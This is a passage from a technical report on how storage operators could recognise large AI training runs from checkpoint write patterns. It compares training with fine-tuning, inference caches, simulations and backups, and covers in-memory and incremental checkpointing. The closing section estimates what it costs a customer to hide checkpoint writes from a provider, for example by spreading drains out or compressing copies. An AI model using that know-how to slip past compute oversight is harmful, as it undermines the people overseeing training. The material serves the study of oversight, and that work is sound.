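In the third phase, the texts were three times as long again and each step processed about as many tokens as before, so the steps should have taken even longer. But the interval between saves fell by more than half, so the developers must have reduced the number of steps between saves. To an operator, training would have seemed to slow down and then more than double in speed, although the second change was mostly or entirely due to a new save setting. The operator could have dated both changes correctly, but would have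 needed other evidence, such as the customer's account, to learn what had changed.

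## Which other workloads write to storage in a similar way?

Other kinds of AI training resemble pretraining most closely, because they use the same software to save the same kinds of arrays. Inference, scientific simulations, backups and dataset copies can also write terabytes to storage, but their files, timing and growth usually differ from checkpoints'. An operator can rule out many of these non-training workloads and still not know what kind of training a customer is doing.

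### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specialized dataset. In full fine-tuning, the optimizer updates every parameter, so a full checkpoint holds the same arrays as in pretraining and is just as large. Fine-tuning all 501.3 billion of Beam's parameters with Adam would produce full checkpoints of about 6 TB each, at 12 bytes per parameter.

Later training stages differ from pretraining mainly in duration. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 21.9 days for pretraining, followed by stages of 69 and 25 hours in which the developers trained the same model on longer texts. A few days of large drains would fit a later stage like these, but could also come from a pretraining run that the developer abandoned or moved to another cluster.

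The first files a run reads are a better clue. Fine-tuning often starts from a weights-only export, which for Beam is 1.0 TB in BF16, and then writes checkpoints six times as large. A pretraining run that resumes also needs the optimizer state, so the files it reads add up to a full checkpoint. The operator needs request logs to make this comparison and has to count each file once, because many machines may read the same one.

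Lockwood notes that VAST's records cover both pretraining and fine-tuning, but his 2025 survey doesn't report them separately, so some of its 40 large runs may have been fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning is expensive, so many developers train a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the original model unchanged. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, one *d* × *r* and the other *r* × *k*, and adds their product to the original. The number *r*, called the rank, is small, so the run trains *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*.

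One matrix in each of Beam's attention layers (the parts of the model that let each token draw on earlier ones) measures 5,120 by 6,144 and holds 31.5 million numbers. At rank 16, LoRA would train 16 × (5,120 + 6,144) = 180,224 numbers in its place, or 0.6% as many. Repeating the calculation for the other matrices gives these checkpoint sizes:

| Fine-tuning method for Beam | Parameters trained | Checkpoint at 12 bytes per parameter |
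|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 501.3 billion | 6.0 TB |
| LoRA at rank 16 on the attention layers and every expert | 4.7 billion | 56 GB |
| LoRA at rank 16 on the four main attention matrices per layer | 29 million | 0.35 GB |

An adapter save of 0.35 GB would be indistinguishable from ordinary logs and uploads, and even one of 56 GB is less than 1% of the size of a full checkpoint. An operator watching for bursts of several terabytes would miss nearly all adapter training.

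Full fine-tuning of smaller models can also be hard to spot, because small clusters often have slow storage. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on one or a few GPUs, measured a write speed of about 50 MB/s to network storage. At that speed, the full checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter model (168 GB at 12 bytes per parameter) would take 56 minutes to write and would look like a slow upload instead of a burst.

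### Reinforcement learning

Beam's schedule saves a checkpoint every two steps in reinforcement learning and every 250 in pretraining. A storage operator can see the time between checkpoints but not the number of steps, and reinforcement-learning steps take much longer, so the difference is harder to spot than the step counts suggest.

Reflection's figures imply that Beam's pretraining steps took about 3.1 seconds each. At about 50.3 million tokens per step, 23.8 trillion tokens took about 473,000 steps, and Reflection spent 77% of the 21.9 days on steps it kept. Saves 250 steps apart would have come about every 13 minutes, close to the 10-minute median in Lockwood's 2026 survey.

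Reflection does not give the length of a reinforcement-learning step, but we can estimate it roughly. The model made more than 80 million attempts at tasks in about four weeks, or about 33 per second. If each step used 4,096 attempts, as in a later stage of Beam's training, a step took about two minutes and a save came about every four minutes. Verma had much less hardware, and a step normally took 735 seconds with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs. Saving after every step would have put saves at least 12 minutes apart, almost the same interval as in Beam's pretraining.

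The time between saves alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of training, even when the number of steps between saves differs by a factor of 125. The intervals of 4 and 13 minutes differ by a factor of about three, while the intervals in ByteDance's pretraining runs range from 28 to 117 minutes, a factor of about four.

The movement of new weights would be a clearer sign of reinforcement learning. At its largest, Beam's system used 1,920 GPUs to train the model and 8,576 to run it on tasks, and the GPUs running it needed new weights after every step. Software that passed these weights through shared storage would write a 1.0 TB export every few minutes, and many machines would read it immediately, which pretraining doesn't require.

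Reflection's serving machines, which run the model, instead copied the new weights directly from the training machines' memory and relayed them to one another. An update took 12 seconds and bypassed shared storage. Completed attempts also stayed on the serving machines until the training machines collected them. The system did store execution records, but the largest transfers that distinguish reinforcement learning from pretraining did not go through shared storage.

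The operator could still look at which machines write. Reflection's machines have four GPUs each, so at most 480 of them trained the model during reinforcement learning, compared with 1,536 in pretraining. If they all shared the saving, each would have written about 30 GB of a 14.5 TB checkpoint, compared with 5 GB of a 7.7 TB one in pretraining. A provider that also rented out the GPUs would notice that most of the customer's machines never wrote any part of a checkpoint. However, some pretraining software also has only a subset of machines write, so this would at most hint at reinforcement learning.

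Pretraining and reinforcement learning also differ in how often they restart from a checkpoint. Beam's pretraining recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours, and each recovery required a checkpoint. Reflection recorded 99 failures during four weeks of reinforcement learning, but only about 16 of them affected the training machines, or one every 42 hours. When a serving machine failed, the system could replace it without stopping the training job or loading a checkpoint. Estimating cluster size from restarts would therefore make the reinforcement-learning job look much smaller than the pretraining job, although it used about 10,500 GPUs and pretraining used 6,144.

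### Inference and attention caches

Inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, mostly reads from storage. A new server has to load the weights, which for Beam are 1.0 TB in BF16 or about 0.3 TB in the four-bit version. After that, it can answer requests without reading the weights from storage again.

Many inference systems also write to storage so that they can reuse earlier computation. For every token, each attention layer computes numbers called keys and values, which the model uses again when it processes later tokens. The software stores them in a KV cache. When a user returns to a long conversation, the server can load this cache instead of processing the whole conversation again. These caches have outgrown the memory of many servers, so developers now move some of them to solid-state drives.

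*Gandalf* (Irawan, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much cache data this could produce, using two one-day records of requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It calculates the caches that two open-weight models would have generated for those requests. The daily totals were 81 and 98 TB for the smaller model and 199 and 240 TB for the larger one. At those rates, a 30 TB data-center disk could wear out in less than a year.

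| Source of data | Approximate total per day |
|---|---|
| Solar Open's checkpoints | 12 TB |
| Attention caches for the Claude Code records | 81–240 TB |
| Beam's pretraining checkpoints, if the schedule never changed | 665 TB |

Daily volume therefore can't identify training runs. The caches would total at least six times as much data as Solar Open's checkpoints, but only a fraction as much as Beam's.

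How the write rate changes over time is more useful than the daily total. A daily total of 81 to 240 TB, spread evenly, is 0.9 to 2.8 GB/s, whereas the drains in Lockwood's 2025 survey ran at 50 to 200 GB/s and then stopped. Cache writes come from separate requests, so they should rise and fall with the number of users instead of arriving from every machine at once.

*Characterizing Predictability—Throughput Trade-offs of KV-Cache SSD Offloading in LMCache for LLM Serving* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) recorded such writes on a single workstation. The tests sent 100 short requests at a time to a model that used LMCache, a popular open-source program for storing attention caches. When the requests varied, the newer version of LMCache wrote 2 to 5 GB per test, or about 20 to 50 MB per request. When all 100 requests were identical, it wrote 12 MB once and read it back for each of the other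 99.

The older version produced irregular spikes instead of one burst per request because it handed its data to the operating system, which collected the writes in memory and sent them to disk on its own schedule. A spike in writes on one machine is therefore weak evidence of a checkpoint. Such spikes would resemble a drain only if hundreds of servers sent their collected writes to disk together, at regular intervals.

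He and colleagues used prompts of at most about 450 tokens, far shorter than those of many coding assistants. *KVStream* (2026), a system for managing attention caches, was tested on agent sessions with prompts averaging 62,000 tokens. Processing a new prompt of that length would write far more than 50 MB, but each request in a session usually repeats most of the previous text. StorageReview's *The Token Efficient Path for Long Context Inference* describes a week of Claude Code traffic in which 98.16% was cache reads and 0.02% was entirely new input.

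Machines also read from a cache often, whereas in training they mostly read from shared storage when a job starts. Unlike the data stored during training, a cache stops growing once it fills its allotted space, and each new entry then replaces an old one. In Irawan and colleagues' records, the caches in active use never exceeded 8.6 TB, though the total generated each day was many times larger. Lockwood's procedure requires stored data to grow, so it would probably reject a full cache.

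These studies concern disks inside the serving machines, which the operator of shared storage cannot see. Some companies also keep caches outside those machines. Irawan and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's system for its V4.1 model holds some caches in persistent storage for at least 72 hours, and Lockwood includes attention caches in a diagram of the data that AI systems exchange with file and object storage. Measurements from such a shared system would better show what a cloud provider sees.

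### Simulations, backups and datasets

Scientific simulations are the oldest source of regular checkpoints. A weather or fluid simulation divides space into cells, repeatedly calculates how each one changes, and periodically saves them all in case a machine fails. The turbulence simulation that Tarraf and colleagues analyzed wrote about 7 GB every 77 minutes, roughly a thousandth the size of Beam's checkpoints. But a simulation that fills a supercomputer's memory can save terabytes, at intervals as regular as a training run's.

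One way to distinguish a simulation from a training run is to compare the size of the checkpoint with the machines' combined memory. A simulation usually divides one problem among all its machines, so each holds different data and a full save can be a large share of their combined memory. A large training run holds many copies of the model but saves only one. Beam's pretraining checkpoint came to 1.25 GB per GPU, less than 0.5% of each GPU's roughly 288 GB of memory. This test is less reliable if a training run has only a few copies of the model or a simulation saves only part of its data.

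The reads after a failure could also help, because a high ratio of reads to writes is evidence of training. Each machine in a simulation generally needs only its own part of the saved state, so it reads about as much as it wrote. In the ByteDance runs, each machine read at least 60 times as much as it had written. Reflection's software keeps the ratio lower by having a few processes load the checkpoint and pass it to the others, so a low ratio is not evidence of a simulation.

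Backups tend to run daily or weekly and copy whatever files the customer has, so their total size and number of files change with the customer's data. After the first full copy, many backup programs send only new or altered files. By contrast, successive checkpoints from one run are almost exactly the same size. In Lablup's records, the same 48 machines write about 26 GB each at every save, which would be unusual in a backup.

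Copies between data centers are also slower than most drains. Chen and colleagues found an average of 208 tasks competing for ByteDance's long-distance links, including data migration, log collection and model testing. Each task often had less than 1 GB/s of bandwidth available. At 1 GB/s, a 5 TB copy takes 83 minutes, longer than the interval between checkpoints in most of the runs they describe.

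Preparing training data can produce much larger writes than checkpointing, but a dataset is normally written once and kept. One ByteDance text dataset took up about 20 TB in 20,000 files, and a multimodal one about 6 PB (6,000 TB) in more than three million. Writing either would cause a long rise in stored data, without checkpointing's pauses between drains or its regular deletion of old copies.

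Developers also have reason not to store every version of a dataset. Chen and colleagues estimate that decoded and resized images and video would take up 50 to 100 times as much space as the originals, so ByteDance's software decodes and resizes the originals during training. For Beam, Reflection kept its prepared text in Google's cloud storage and copied it to file storage in the training cluster before production runs. A large copy like this would be better evidence of training if regular drains from the same customer followed it.

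### Logs and tests around a training run

Training runs have other features that could help an operator identify them. For example, some developers save logits for debugging. These writes can hide checkpoints, but they also reveal the length of a training step, which checkpoint times do not.

In ByteDance's large text run, logits arrived every 8.3 seconds and checkpoints every 28 minutes. An operator with request logs could divide the second interval by the first to find that the developer saved a checkpoint every 200 steps. Per-minute totals would be too coarse for this, because each minute would contain about seven steps.

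Logit writes may also indicate how the run is going. ByteDance's developers turn on logit saving early in training, after changes to the settings, or when they are investigating unstable training. If these writes resumed after weeks without them, the operator could suspect a new phase or a problem.

ByteDance's tests of unfinished models, which run on separate clusters because they don't need the newest GPUs, leave a more complicated trail. Chen and colleagues timed one test of the large multimodal model:

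| Stage | Data read | Data written | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining the checkpoint's pieces and dropping the optimizer state | 2.6 TB, from another data center | 1.7 TB | 2 h 3 min |
| Rearranging the weights for the test machines | 0.9 TB | 1.4 TB | 18 min |
| Loading the model and running the tests | 9.0 TB | None | 1 h 55 min |

At the usual rate of one test every 1,000 steps, this model would be tested about every five hours. Each time, the test cluster would receive more than 3 TB of new files, even though no training happens there. A simple detector might mistake this for a training run with a long checkpoint interval.

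The write rate would help correct the mistake. Writes averaged only 0.24 GB/s while the pieces were being combined and 1.3 GB/s while the weights were being rearranged, far below the rates of the drains in Lockwood's survey. Most of the first stage was spent fetching thousands of small pieces over a slow connection, because more than 60% of the arrays in the checkpoint were smaller than 16 KB.

ByteDance has since changed this process, and the transfer now looks more like a drain. When a scheduled test is due, the storage system starts copying the checkpoint to the test site as soon as the save begins, and sends it in large blocks. An operator at the test site would see a large write at nearly the same time as the save at the training site. A provider that ran both sites could match the two writes and recognize that they came from the same training run.

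ByteDance also starts tests outside the schedule when the training error jumps or the gradients behave strangely, and gives them priority on the network. An extra test between scheduled ones, like the return of logit saving, could therefore be a sign of trouble in the run.

### Testing a detector on mixed workloads

The studies of storage records discussed so far do not measure how often a detector would confuse these workloads. A proper test would use records from many customers of the same storage service, each of whom had confirmed what they were running. The researchers would hide this information from the detector and include difficult cases, such as simulations that save terabytes and test clusters that receive a new checkpoint every few hours. They would also need to report how often the detector mistook simulations for AI training separately from how often it mistook reinforcement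 learning for pretraining. The first error could lead a provider to question the wrong customer, while the second would matter only if different rules applied to the two kinds of training.

The test would also need many customers who were not training models. Even if a detector raised no false alarms among 100 such customers, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 customers with no false alarms.

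## What is left to see when checkpoints stay in memory or on local disks?

A detector on shared storage can find only the checkpoints written there. Some developers now keep their most frequent checkpoints in the training machines' memory or on their local disks, because saving there takes seconds and a failed run can reload them quickly. These developers aren't trying to hide anything, but the operator of shared storage sees fewer, and sometimes smaller, bursts of writes. Most runs still need some copies outside the cluster, and an uncompressed full checkpoint written to shared storage is as large as before.

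### Copies in another machine's memory

A checkpoint held in one machine's memory is lost if that machine fails, so in-memory checkpointing puts a second copy on another machine. Developers of newer systems usually compare them with GEMINI, a 2023 research system unrelated to Google's model of the same name. GEMINI saves each checkpoint to the memory of other machines in the training cluster, sending it over spare capacity on the training network, as Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues explain in *Checkmate*.

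*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version. During the forward and backward passes, each GPU copies its weights and optimizer state into its host's memory. The host then sends the optimizer state to a partner machine that handles the same part of another copy of the model. It does not send the weights, because every copy has the same ones and a replacement machine can get them from a surviving machine. Each host alternates between two buffers, so if a failure interrupts a transfer, the copy from the previous step is still complete.

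When a machine fails permanently, a spare replaces it. The spare collects the weights from a surviving copy of the model and the optimizer state from the partner, and the run continues from the last completed step. None of this traffic passes through shared storage. The training network usually has enough capacity for it. On servers with eight consumer GPUs and one 200-gigabit link, *FFTrainer* puts average use of the link at 1% to 3%, because gradients travel in short bursts.

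The partner should be a machine that is unlikely to fail at the same time, but designers disagree about which machine to choose. At ByteDance, when the software cannot quickly find a faulty machine, it removes the whole group of machines that share a piece of the work, including the healthy ones. ByteRobust, the system described in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), therefore places each backup outside every group the original machine belongs to. Han and colleagues chose a neighbor in the same rack for TierCheck because copying to a nearby machine is faster. If the whole rack loses power, TierCheck falls back on shared storage.

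Xie and colleagues estimate how often a run would lose every copy of some piece of its state. Suppose the optimizer state is in *D* pieces, each with *k* backups, and a machine has probability *p* of failing during one step. A piece disappears only if its owner and all its backups fail in the same step, so

risk per step ≤ *D* × *p*^(*k*+1)

With 128 pieces, one backup each and *p* at one in a million, the risk over 100,000 steps is about 1 in 78,000. That assumes machines fail independently, but a network switch can take down many at once. If the copies are behind different switches and each switch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per step, the risk rises to about 13%. A second backup brings it back to 1 in 78,000. The 13% is pessimistic, because with 20-second steps each switch would fail every two or three days.

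### What the faster saves cost

| System | Largest test | Slowdown when saving at every step | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRobust | 16,384 GPUs | Under 0.9% | 10 to 109 seconds on average for most faults |
| PHOENIX | 512 GPUs | None measurable | Under 40 seconds |
| FFTrainer | 128 GPUs | Almost none | 29 seconds |
| TierCheck | 16 GPUs | 11% to 15% | 9 to 26 seconds |

The teams measured recovery differently, so the table doesn't rank the systems, but it shows that recovery without shared storage can take well under a minute. In Xie and colleagues' tests, restarting from an ordinary checkpoint took 150 seconds on average, and the run then had to repeat the work it had done since that checkpoint. TierCheck recovered in 9 to 10 seconds when only the software had crashed, in 18 seconds when a machine had failed, and in 24 to 26 seconds when it had to fetch everything from remote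 storage.

The slowdown can be much larger in other setups. Wan and colleagues tried GEMINI's method with a save at every step. It cut training speed by 30% for a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs but only 3% for a 256-billion-parameter model on 16,384, probably in part because each GPU had less state to copy. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) compared recovery methods on eight older GPUs and found that copying to another machine's memory added between 3.7% and 176% to the training time, depending on how the GPUs divided the work. A developer near the top of that range has little reason to give up ordinary checkpoints.

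ByteDance also wanted to make its runs less dependent on shared storage. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 1,104 incidents caused by errors in HDFS, the company's shared file system. These made up 2% of all incidents in its language-model training jobs. A run that saves to memory can continue through such an error.

### Recovery without loading a checkpoint

Engineers sometimes call recovery "checkpointless" when a run can resume without loading a checkpoint from storage. The name is a little misleading, because most of these methods still keep copies of the state somewhere.

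At every training step, FFTrainer backs up only the state that no other machine has. It transfers the rest, which several machines already hold, only after a failure. This helped cut recovery from about 1,000 seconds to 29, but much of the gain came from faster ways to detect the failure, start the software on a replacement machine and reconnect the machines.

Just-in-time checkpointing goes further and makes no regular saves. In Aljbab and Barrak's version, the software saves only when it receives a warning that a machine is about to become unavailable. The save took about 0.9 seconds in one of their tests. This method can't protect a run from a crash that comes without warning. If a developer sent these saves to shared storage, the operator would see bursts at irregular times, each close to an interruption. CheckFree, which Han and colleagues mention among related systems, keeps no copy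 of the lost layers. It replaces them with a weighted average of neighboring layers, so the run resumes from an approximation.

Checkmate, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, avoids copying the state out of the GPUs. It relies on the optimizer's update being deterministic, which means anyone with the old state and the new gradients can calculate the new state. It also relies on the gradients already crossing the network at every step, when the copies of the model average them.

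The software on the training machines marks one complete set of averaged gradients per step. Programmable network switches detect the mark and send a duplicate of those gradients to a separate group of machines without GPUs, which the paper calls the shadow cluster. Those machines apply the same update to their own copy of the model and optimizer state, so they always have a checkpoint from the latest step. On a prototype with 12 training machines and four shadow machines, this had almost no effect on training speed.

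Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that the shadow cluster would use 166,000 machine-hours for a run like the largest Llama 3 model's. That is about 128 machines over the run's 54 days. The GPU time lost to saving checkpoints and repeating work would fall from over 300,000 hours to 4,367. They estimate the net savings at $2.6 million after the cost of the extra machines.

A storage operator would see none of this, but a provider that controls the network might see a lot. Bhardwaj and colleagues' figures imply that each training step in that run took between 3.5 and 7 seconds. If the gradients took two bytes per parameter, the switches would send the shadow cluster 810 GB per step, or roughly 115 to 230 GB/s. The drains in Lockwood's 2025 survey ran at similar speeds, but this traffic would continue throughout the run. The shadow machines could also lose power. If they saved their own copies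 to shared storage to guard against that, the checkpoints would come from machines without GPUs.

### A full checkpoint on one machine's disk

A run small enough to train on one machine can keep its full checkpoints out of the operator's sight. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes such a run at Snowflake, an American software company. The run used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, to fix problems in software. One machine with eight GPUs did the training, and three others generated the model's attempts.

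Every 15 steps, the software saved a full checkpoint of 923 GB to the training machine's own solid-state disks instead of the shared file system. At an average of 22.4 minutes per step, the saves would be about 5.6 hours apart. Each save took about 70 seconds. Yao and He accept that they would lose the checkpoint if someone replaced the machine.

The 923 GB checkpoint covered about 125 billion parameters, or 7.4 bytes per parameter (7.9 if the gigabytes are binary). That is fairly close to the eight or so bytes that Muon, which the run used for most of its weights, should need by the usual accounting. The checkpoint left out a table of 51 billion parameters that the training did not change, so even an operator who saw the checkpoint would have underestimated the size of the whole model.

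The software also exported the weights in BF16 for serving and evaluation. If it sent these exports to shared storage, they would be the only part of the checkpointing that the operator saw. The model had 180 billion parameters, including the table and a small component for predicting several tokens at once, so a complete export was 360 GB. Each export wrote only about 225 GB of new data, because the software did not rewrite the files that never changed. It gave the existing files a second name in the new folder, which takes almost no space. An operator who divided the bytes written by two bytes per parameter would get 112 billion parameters, which is 38% too low. Listing the files in the folder would show the full 360 GB and give the right count.

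### Saving only what has changed

Developers can also keep using shared storage but write less to it. An incremental checkpoint contains only the changes since an earlier one, and a compressed checkpoint stores the same information in fewer bytes. Both make burst size a less reliable indicator of model size.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LayerCheck*, save a layer only after it has changed enough. At each step, their software divides the average change in a layer's weights by the average size of those weights:

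change in one step = mean |*W*(*t*) − *W*(*t* − 1)| / mean |*W*(*t* − 1)|

It adds these values up and saves the layer, with its optimizer state, when the sum reaches a threshold, usually 0.001 adjusted for the learning rate. The software also saves any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without a save. After a failure, it combines the latest copy of each layer, even though the copies come from different steps. The model was never in this combined state, but in the reported tests the training error stayed within 0.54% of its value in an uninterrupted run.

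They compared the amount written while fine-tuning the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B for 1,692 steps:

| Method | Number of saves | Average size | Total written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint at every step | 1,692 | 106.6 GB | 180 TB |
| LowDiff (compressed gradients) | 930 | 20.7 GB | 19.3 TB |
| LayerCheck | 277 | 4.35 GB | 1.2 TB |

LayerCheck wrote 16 times less than LowDiff for this model, and 22.6 times less for a three-billion-parameter one. However, few developers write a full checkpoint to storage at every step. LayerCheck's 1.2 TB is equivalent to 11 full checkpoints, or one every 150 steps. Four of the five ByteDance runs described earlier saved every 200 steps. On that schedule, full checkpoints would have produced about a quarter less data than LayerCheck did.

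The bigger difference for an operator is the pattern of writes. Most of LayerCheck's saves held a single layer and came whenever a layer crossed the threshold, so the regular large bursts disappeared. An operator who applied the 14-byte rule to an average save would estimate 311 million parameters for a model that has 7.6 billion. The operator could still work out the true size from the files the customer keeps, because resuming after a failure requires a copy of every layer, and the latest copies together are as large as a full checkpoint. LayerCheck also writes one complete checkpoint early in the run.

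Sun and colleagues tested the method only for fine-tuning, on a single machine, with models of up to about seven billion parameters. Weights usually change faster in pretraining, so more layers would probably reach a fixed threshold between saves and the reduction would be smaller.

BitSnap compresses checkpoints instead of skipping layers. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BITSNAP*, save one complete copy of the two-byte weights and then record only the weights that differ from it. One bit per weight marks whether it has changed, and the new values follow. For *n* weights, of which *c* have changed, the size in bytes is

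*n*/8 + 2*c*, compared with 2*n* for a complete copy

If no weights change, the result is 16 times smaller, the paper's headline figure. If 15% change, it is about five times smaller. In a test on GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters), the reduction was close to 16-fold one step after the complete copy and stayed above eightfold for about 10 steps. Checkpoints on shared storage are often hundreds of steps apart, and many more weights may change in that time.

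The weights also account for only two bytes in a checkpoint that stores 14 per parameter. For the other 12, BitSnap groups numbers of similar size and stores each in fewer bits, which roughly halves the space but loses some precision. When Peng and colleagues resumed GPT-2 Medium from such a checkpoint, the training error was about 4.5% off. At best, the two methods together would reduce 14 bytes per parameter to about 6.1. An operator who still assumed 14 would estimate the model at 44% of its true size.

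Incremental schemes need a complete copy to start from, and that copy can reveal the model's size. TierCheck sends small records of changes to remote storage, along with a complete checkpoint every 50 steps in most of the tests. For a 20-billion-parameter model, the data in remote storage grew to 342 GiB as changes accumulated, then jumped by 228 GiB, or about 12 bytes per parameter, to 570 GiB when the next complete copy arrived. It fell to 228 GiB after the software deleted what it no longer needed. An operator who measured the jumps and ignored the small writes between them could estimate the model's size as well as without the incremental scheme.

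### Why some copies still leave the cluster

The simplest reason is that machines can fail together. If a rack or a building loses power, every copy in memory there disappears. Copies on local disks may survive, but nobody can use them until the machines are running again.

Lockwood thinks how often developers copy checkpoints to shared storage depends on how often they lose a whole machine, which accounted for only 5% of failures in Meta's Llama training. He infers this from his 2025 survey, in which runs with larger models used less checkpoint bandwidth per billion parameters, even though larger runs fail more often. He couldn't check this directly because VAST's records don't cover the training machines.

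The 5% figure applies only if local copies survive a GPU failure. Han and colleagues treat a GPU fault as the loss of the machine, because someone has to replace the hardware and the machine's memory is lost. GPU faults made up 58.7% of the unexpected failures in the same Llama run, so a job interrupted every 150 minutes would lose local copies about every four hours instead of every 50 hours. ByteDance's practice of removing whole groups of machines would make these losses even more frequent. A copy in another machine's memory would cover most of them, so a run that has one needs shared storage less often than either figure implies.

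Lockwood's later survey fits his explanation less well. Half the jobs drained a checkpoint at least every 10 minutes, far more often than the rare loss of a machine would require. Asynchronous drains take so little GPU time that developers may see no reason to space them out.

Developers also need older checkpoints so that they can return to a point before an error began, but in-memory systems typically keep only the last step or two. Wan and colleagues point out that if a faulty GPU produces a wrong gradient without an error message, averaging across copies of the model spreads the mistake to every machine. The in-memory backups soon contain it too. In one such case, engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to find the faulty machines. Xie and colleagues leave silent corruption, numerical errors and software bugs to a fallback outside PHOENIX.

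Some rollbacks are deliberate. When ByteDance's engineers install faster training code, they may roll back several steps to check that the new code reproduces the old results exactly. Changes to code or data accounted for 17% of the incidents Wan and colleagues counted. The number of machines may also change between stages of training, and a run's state has to be saved elsewhere before its machines are released.

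Finally, the machines that test or serve a model need its weights. Developers can send them directly between machines, but most will want at least one durable copy of a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

Persistent checkpoints seem to remain common among large developers. Xie and colleagues cite figures from Meta for training on about 100,000 GPUs, where a failure occurs every 18 minutes and developers commonly write a persistent checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If failures were random, only about one interval in six would pass without one, so a run that could restart only from its last persistent checkpoint would barely advance. Developers therefore need faster ways to recover at this scale, but they still write persistent checkpoints. ByteDance had been using ByteRobust for over a year by 2025, and the storage records that Chen and colleagues published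 in 2026 still show ByteDance runs saving to HDFS every 200 or 500 steps.

### What the storage operator still sees

| Design | What reaches shared storage | What the operator can still estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Node-local saves with regular drains | Full checkpoints at a slower pace | Model size and dates of the run |
| Copies in other machines' memory (GEMINI, ByteRobust, PHOENIX, FFTrainer) | Only the separate durable saves | Model size from any full save, but few restarts |
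| TierCheck | Small records of changes and regular complete copies | Model size from the complete copies |
| Just-in-time saves | At most a burst near each interruption | Model size and times of some interruptions |
| Checkmate | Only the separate durable saves | Model size from any full save |
| FlashNext-RL | At most a weights-only export | Number of parameters the run changes |
| LayerCheck | One complete copy, then single layers at irregular times | Model size from the files kept, but not from one burst |
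| BitSnap | Complete copies of the weights, then smaller checkpoints | A range of sizes, often too low |

In most of these designs, the operator loses more information about timing than about size. Beam's pretraining schedule would have produced about 1,900 checkpoints in 21.9 days. If Reflection had kept its frequent saves in memory and sent one full checkpoint a day to shared storage, the operator would have seen about 22 bursts, each still 7.7 TB. One burst would be enough to estimate the model's size. But the operator would need several days instead of under an hour to find a regular pattern, and could use the last burst to date the end of the run only to within a day.

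Restarts would be harder to count, because a replacement machine that gets its state from another machine's memory causes no burst of reads on shared storage. The operator would see only the failures that destroyed the in-memory copies and any deliberate returns to an older checkpoint, so an estimate of cluster size from restarts would be much too low.

Nobody has measured how many large runs already work this way. Lockwood's search for regular drains could easily have missed runs that saved to shared storage only occasionally.

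## What would it cost to hide checkpoint writes on purpose?

A customer who does not want to be recognized can change when checkpoint writes happen, how much data they contain, or where they go. Spreading the writes out over time costs little but leaves their total size visible. Writing much less data can cost millions of dollars in repeated training. Sending the data to storage that the provider does not run costs little and removes most of the evidence. The cost of hiding the writes therefore depends mainly on who controls the storage and the network path to it.

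Heim and colleagues expected that customers disguising their work would be a problem for any attempt to classify it from outside. They thought customers were most likely to do this when they had a strong financial, criminal or political reason to avoid oversight.

### Spreading the writes out

Suppose a run saves a 14 TB checkpoint every 30 minutes, about the size for a trillion parameters at 14 bytes each. At a 10% overlap, each drain takes three minutes at 78 GB/s. If the customer spreads the drain evenly over the whole interval, the rate falls to

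14 TB / 1,800 seconds ≈ 7.8 GB/s

The bursts disappear, and a search for separate peaks, like the one in Lockwood's survey, would miss the run. The GPUs lose no time because each drain still finishes within the interval.

Slower drains mean that the customer has to repeat more work after a failure, because a run can restart only from a complete copy. When a failure occurs, the age of the newest complete copy is, on average, the duration of a drain plus half the interval between checkpoints. That is 18 minutes with three-minute drains and 45 minutes with 30-minute ones, so each failure that requires the shared copy adds an average of 27 minutes of repeated work.

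The operator can still measure the total amount written. The same machines would send 672 TB a day and would stop writing whenever the run was down for long. A steady stream is weaker evidence of training than regular bursts, since logs and data copies can also produce one, but few customers write that much every day.

Retained copies also take up space. In *Beyond Throughput*, a talk from Argonne National Laboratory, Zheng (2025) says that 1,000 checkpoints need 1 PB of capacity. At 14 TB each, this run's checkpoints would fill 14 PB after 1,000 saves, which would take three weeks. A customer who kept only the last complete copy would need far less, but with every save the stored total would still rise from 14 to 28 TB and then drop back. An operator with frequent capacity readings could use those drops to work out the checkpoint's size and the time between saves.

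### Making each copy smaller

A run that has to resume must save its optimizer state, so to write less data the customer must either compress each checkpoint or save fewer of them.

Lossless compression does little to hide a model's size. Peng and colleagues cite a method that shrank models such as GPT-2 by up to 21.9%. The same reduction would take Beam's pretraining checkpoint from 7.7 to 6.0 TB, which still points to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

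Methods that discard information can compress checkpoints much further, in one case up to 70-fold, which would bring Beam's checkpoint down to 110 GB. But Peng and colleagues warn that the training error can jump when a run resumes from such a copy, and that recovering may take hundreds or thousands of steps. At Beam's 3.1 seconds per step, a 1,000-step recovery would take the customer 52 minutes after every restart from a compressed copy. Sun and colleagues add that the compression methods they reviewed are mostly meant for local checkpoints or smaller projects, so a developer would be trusting an expensive run to software that few have tried at that scale.

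Writing fewer copies is safer because each one is intact, but it hides less because every full copy that reaches shared storage still shows the checkpoint's size.

### What daily copies would have cost Beam

*Beam Model Technical Report* gives enough detail to estimate how much training time a developer would lose by writing fewer checkpoints. Pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, including 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. In the remaining 20.2 days, the run recovered from 103 interruptions, an average of one every 4.7 hours. The median time to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes, and training then took about half an hour to get back to 90% of its normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again while it was still speeding up.

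After each failure, the whole job restarted from its previous checkpoint. Saves were about 13 minutes apart, so the job repeated an average of 6.5 minutes of work per failure, or 11 hours over the run.

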